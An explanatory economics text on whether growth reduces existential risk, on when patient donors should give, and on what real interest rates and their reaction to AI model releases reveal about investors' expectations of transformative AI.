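Jones's models treat a world that stops developing AI as free of extinction risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner object that stopping is safe only if no existing technology is dangerous. If nuclear weapons and engineered diseases carry a combined extinction risk of 0.1% a year and technology stands still, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another ten thousand years.

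Growth can lower the total risk in two ways. The first is by bringing forward technology that removes existing dangers. An earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) models this for the case where the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Passing through a dangerous stage twice as fast then halves the risk accumulated during it, because it halves the time spent there. The yearly risk may rise in the next few years, because dangerous inventions also arrive sooner, but the total falls if technology eventually makes the world safe. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

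Growth also makes people willing to pay more for safety. In the 2024 model, a planner can give up consumption to reduce the hazard. While people are poor, they need the consumption, so the planner adopts risky technologies as they appear. Once people are rich, another dollar adds little to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so the planner restricts dangerous technology more and more. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution, which on some accounts follows the same path as countries develop.

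Whether the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to survive depends on η. The benefit of 1% more consumption is proportional to c^(1−η). With η above 1, this benefit shrinks as people get richer, while the value of humanity's future approaches a fixed ceiling. The planner then reduces the hazard so quickly that the total risk over all time stays finite, which gives humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. With η at exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is so slow that catastrophe eventually becomes certain. A high η makes Jones's planner accept only small risks from AI, but in this model it is also the reason growth leads to safety.

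Patience affects how soon the planner acts, but not whether long-run survival is possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a richer planner behaves much like a more patient one, because both care more about the future relative to another dollar today. With the parameters of their simulation, once utility is close to its ceiling, halving the discount rate changes safety policy about as much as 23 years of 2% growth.

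That simulation uses an η of 1.5, a discount rate of 2% and a present hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points.

So far the dangers have come from having a technology, but they may come instead from developing it, as in Jones's models. If each new step carries a fixed risk, taking the steps faster only moves the same risk to an earlier date, whereas stopping avoids the risk of the later steps. If hurrying makes each step more dangerous, faster growth raises the total risk. The 2025 version, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), concludes that in that case the safest growth rate may be limited but is still above zero, as long as existing technology carries any risk.

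The result is weaker as an argument about AI in particular, because it concerns an acceleration of all technology together. In one of the 2024 examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero. Faster progress in AI alone could have that effect if safety research did not keep up. The claim that wealth leads to safety also assumes a planner who responds well to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies.

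Their objection is also much stronger against stopping for ever than against a short pause. Suppose other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year and AI would end them. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to reduce the risk from AI by an extra 0.1 percentage points. In the delay calculation, this raises the threshold from 0.14 to 0.24 percentage points if ρ is 1%, and from zero to 0.1 if ρ is zero.

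## What do market interest rates tell patient donors and AI forecasters?

If the Ramsey rule describes markets, interest rates depend partly on how impatient investors are and what they expect. Some philanthropists use rates to judge how impatient other people are, and so whether to give now or later. Some AI forecasters use them to judge how much growth or extinction risk investors expect.

### The case for giving later

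In 2018, Philip Trammell argued that donors who care equally about all generations can usually do more good by investing their money and giving it away later. Suppose investors earn 7% a year (r) and discount their own future wellbeing at 2% (δ). Under the Ramsey rule, ηg must then be 5%. Because people are getting richer, it takes 5% more money each year to raise their wellbeing by the same amount. A donor with no pure time preference, whose money grows by 7%, can therefore buy about 2% more wellbeing by waiting a year. After a century, the same donation does about seven times as much good.

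Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) discuss land leases in a podcast interview with Trammell. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright, so someone who buys land and leases it out for a century gets full use of it afterwards for about a tenth of the purchase price.

The cost of helping people may rise faster than the interest rate for a while, as in poor countries that are catching up with rich ones. Trammell argues that this cannot last, because a donor can always give money to ordinary investors, and the cost of helping them rises by only 5% a year. In the interview, he estimates that after about 279 years, even giving to typical investors in rich countries would do more good than giving to the world's poorest people today. The investors would be 250 times as rich as now, but the fund would have grown 165,000-fold at a return of 4.4%. The estimate assumes that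 extra money still improves wellbeing at such incomes.

The yearly gain from waiting is δ, which donors cannot infer from market returns alone. In the earlier example of a 5% return, δ could be 3% or 1%, depending on η. Waiting a century multiplies the good done by about 20 if δ is 3% and by 2.7 if it is 1%.

Trammell limited the argument to money that raises wellbeing around the time the donor spends it. The argument does not cover research, which can improve every later donation. It also does not cover spending to reduce extinction risk, since a larger fund is useless after an extinction that earlier spending could have prevented. He also thought that learning where to give mattered far more than other people's impatience.

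### How much a lone donor should spend

Taken literally, the argument tells a donor to invest for ever. It stops applying once the fund is so large that its own spending runs into diminishing returns. The simplest case is a donor who is the only funder of a cause and has an η of 1, so that spending x a year produces ln x of value. The donor maximises

∫ e^(−δt) ln x(t) dt

An extra dollar spent at time t adds e^(−δt)/x(t) to this total, and the donor has to set aside e^(−rt) dollars today to pay for it. In the best plan, a dollar set aside today does equal good whichever date it is for, which requires

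x(t) = x(0)e^((r−δ)t)

The money needed today for the whole plan is then x(0) × ∫ e^(−δt) dt = x(0)/δ. Setting this equal to the fund, W, gives

x(0) = δW

If η is 1, the donor should spend a share δ of the fund every year, whatever the interest rate. With a fund of $1 billion, that is $1 million a year if δ is 0.1% and $20 million if δ is 2%. A higher return makes saved money grow faster, but it also means the donor will be spending more later, when another dollar does less good, and these two effects cancel exactly. If η is 2, they no longer cancel, and the share is (δ + r)/2, where r is the return. At a 5% return, the donor with a δ of 0.1% would then spend about $25 million a year.

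### Patient and impatient funders of the same cause

Most causes have several funders. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models funders who pay for a single public good, such as a park or a body of research, and who differ only in patience and budget size. In the simplest versions, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient funder pays for everything later.

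The following illustration uses an η of 1 and assumes that both funders fix their plans in advance. The patient funder has a δ of 1%, to allow for extinction or the loss of the fund. The impatient funder faces the same risks and has a pure time preference of 2%, which makes a δ of 3%. From the handover date T, the patient funder is alone and spends 1% of the fund each year. The impatient funder's last payments must match that level, since otherwise one of them would gain by moving money across the date. Writing B for each starting budget, with subscripts for the impatient (I) and patient (P) funders, the handover comes at

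T = (1/δ_I) × ln(1 + δ_I B_I / (δ_P B_P))

The patient funder waits 46 years if the two budgets are equal and 190 years if it has 1% of the total money. Until the handover, the value of holding on to a dollar grows at 2% a year, the difference between the two discount rates, so waiting makes each dollar worth 2.5 times as much in the first case and about 45 times as much in the second. This is why Trammell finds that the relative gain from acting patiently typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share shrinks. The impatient funder's large budget already covers the early years, so a small addition would achieve little.

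Trammell's rough estimate for equal funds is also about fifty years. For a fund meant to raise human consumption in general, where the other "funders" are everyone who spends money, his estimate is on the order of a thousand years. He accepts that such a fund would probably not last that long, although waiting would still have the highest expected value.

Patient funders are also at a disadvantage in this model, because an impatient funder who knows that someone else will cover the later years can spend faster. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. Laws that force foundations to pay out a minimum share each year also hinder patient funders by making them spend like impatient ones.

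### Objections to waiting

Critics of the 2018 argument doubted that impatience explains much of what investors earn. Shares pay more than safe bonds partly because they may lose value when investors most need the money. Suppose a 7% return is made up of a 2% safe rate and 5 percentage points of compensation for risk. If growth is 2% and η is 1, ηg explains the whole safe rate, leaving none to impatience. The donor's extra return is then payment for bearing risk. Trammell considered this the most likely way for his argument to fail, though he thought the evidence showed that people are both impatient and risk-averse.

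A fund may also be lost, seized or diverted to other purposes. Investors demand a higher return for the risks that all property faces, which helps offset those risks for a donor who waits. But they demand nothing extra for a danger that threatens only long-lived charitable foundations. If that danger is 2% a year, it cancels the whole gain in Trammell's example. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) guesses that governments would almost certainly outlaw such foundations if they grew as large as the arithmetic implies. Trammell's suggestions in the interview include paying for better legal protection, and Wiblin proposes splitting a fund whenever it becomes too big, but neither approach has much of a record over centuries.

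Trammell treats extinction risk like the general risk to property. If everyone expects an extra 1% yearly chance of extinction, the interest rate should be one percentage point higher, which compensates the patient donor for the danger. This argument works only if investors have noticed the danger.

Bouchard also objects that recipients could invest the money themselves. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people today and they earn 7% a year, they will have $8.68 trillion in a century, the same as a foundation would. If they would rather spend it, presumably spending helps them more. Trammell replies that people discount their own future and care less about their descendants than about themselves. A donor who gives those descendants full weight should therefore be more patient than the recipients.

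Bouchard also calculates how many lives the money could save. At $5,500 each, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives now. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.2 million, because the cost would have risen by about 7.5% a year, slightly faster than the fund. Trammell replies that giving now may well be better than giving in exactly a hundred years, but that some later date is probably better still. In practice, donors would find it difficult to recognise that date when it comes.

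### Reading AI forecasts from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use the same rule to infer what investors believe about AI from real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer want to save less or borrow more, because another dollar will do little for them later. People who expect to be dead by then also have little reason to save. Either belief should push interest rates up.

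With δ split into its two parts, the rate is r = ρ + h + ηg. If ρ is 1%, η is 1 and there is no extinction risk, ordinary growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%. If investors expected 10% growth, the rate would be 11%. If they expected 2% growth and a 2% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 5%, the same as with 4% growth and no extinction risk. A high rate therefore would not show whether investors expected faster growth or feared extinction. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that serves human goals as technology that raises growth above 30% a year, which would imply a rate above 31%.

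Their evidence comes partly from government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates on these bonds were higher, growth over the following 10 to 20 years tended to be higher too. They also combine ordinary bond yields with professional forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries, and find that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates.

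This supports the rule for ordinary changes in growth. The long-run comparisons contain less information than the number of data points suggests, because the periods overlap. The American data begin in 1999, so by 2022 only a few 20-year periods were complete, and they covered nearly the same years. No country in modern times has had decades of 30% growth on which to test the larger prediction.

In the original version of their argument, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives the American 30-year real rate as 1.6% in May 2023. It also treats a one-year rate of 1.2% as evidence against advanced AI within 20 years, but a one-year rate reflects expectations for one year only. In March 2026,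 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not appeared in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Low rates are strong evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth or extinction soon, but much weaker evidence that they see no smaller chance of either. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that, when a 30-year bond is repaid, everyone will be dead or so rich that another dollar is worthless. The bond's price should then fall by 20%, which adds only about 0.7 percentage points to its yearly yield. Even a 50% chance adds only 2.3 points. The simple Ramsey rule does not predict the level of rates accurately enough to detect the 0.7-point effect. For example, with ρ at 1% and η at 1, a rate of 1.6% implies growth of 0.6%, which is lower than most economists expect even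 without AI.

### What happened when new models came out

Changes in rates may be more informative than their level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the latest version, from July 2026, long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

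The fall was concentrated around releases that seemed to be good news about the pace of progress. Andrews and Farboodi classified 17 releases as good news because forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their median date for general AI closer. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. Chow and colleagues would predict a rise in yields, not a fall, if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction.

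The statistical evidence is fairly good for so few events. Andrews and Farboodi tested it by comparing the release dates with random dates in the same years. Across all releases, and after correcting for the number of bonds tested, the fall was significant in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, but not in a window of 30. For the good-news releases it was significant in both. Leaving out any one release made little difference, but leaving out certain groups of two or three removed the significance. More than half of the releases were in 2025, when the windows overlapped heavily.

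Under a simple version of the rule with an η of 2, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for better AI to have either effect, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, including that AI profits go to wealthy people who save much of them, and that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Their data don't show which explanation is right, but they do suggest that investors take AI seriously enough to change the price of assets with no direct connection to it.

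### Why faster growth might not raise rates

Uncertainty about growth lowers market interest rates for the same reason that it lowers a cautious planner's discount rate. With σ² again the variance of growth, the version of the rule that Chow and colleagues use is

r = δ + ηg − ½η²σ²

The correction given earlier, ½η(η + 1)σ², is slightly larger because g there is the growth of average consumption, while here it is the average of the possible growth rates. Both versions give the same interest rate.

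The correction is much larger when investors are unsure about the growth rate over decades, because the range of possible outcomes widens every year. Suppose AI raises expected annual growth over the next 30 years from 2% to 4%, but the rate that prevails over that period has a standard deviation of 3 points. With η at 1, the extra growth adds 2 points to the 30-year interest rate and the uncertainty subtracts 1.35, so the rate rises by 0.65. With η at 2, the extra growth adds 4 points and the uncertainty subtracts 5.4, so the rate falls by 1.4. Andrews and Farboodi find little sign that changes in uncertainty explain the movements in rates around model releases, though uncertainty could still hold down the general level of rates.

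Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that growth might not do this if AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, or if people care only about how much they have compared with others. The danger of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

The gains may also go to a small part of the population. Two models by Caleb Maresca show how much interest rates depend on who gets them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025) assumes that each household will control a share of AI labour that depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to own capital beforehand. Anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of that future share, so lenders demand higher interest. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and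 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

A later model gives the opposite result. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes an economy in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, good news about AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the households whose choices set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Average growth is then the wrong number to use in the Ramsey rule, because those households don't expect their own consumption to grow at that rate.

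Whether markets are right about AI also matters to patient donors. Suppose the interest rate is 3%, but a donor expects AI to bring growth of 10%. If η is 1, the cost of producing a given amount of wellbeing would rise by 10% a year while the donor's bonds earned 3%, so waiting a year would reduce the good done by about 7%. If the donor instead expects ordinary growth and a 2% yearly chance of extinction that the market has ignored, waiting would reduce the good done by about 1% a year. A donor who expects fast growth might still gain by waiting if they hold shares in companies that profit from AI and those shares rise faster than other people's incomes, but no investment helps against extinction.
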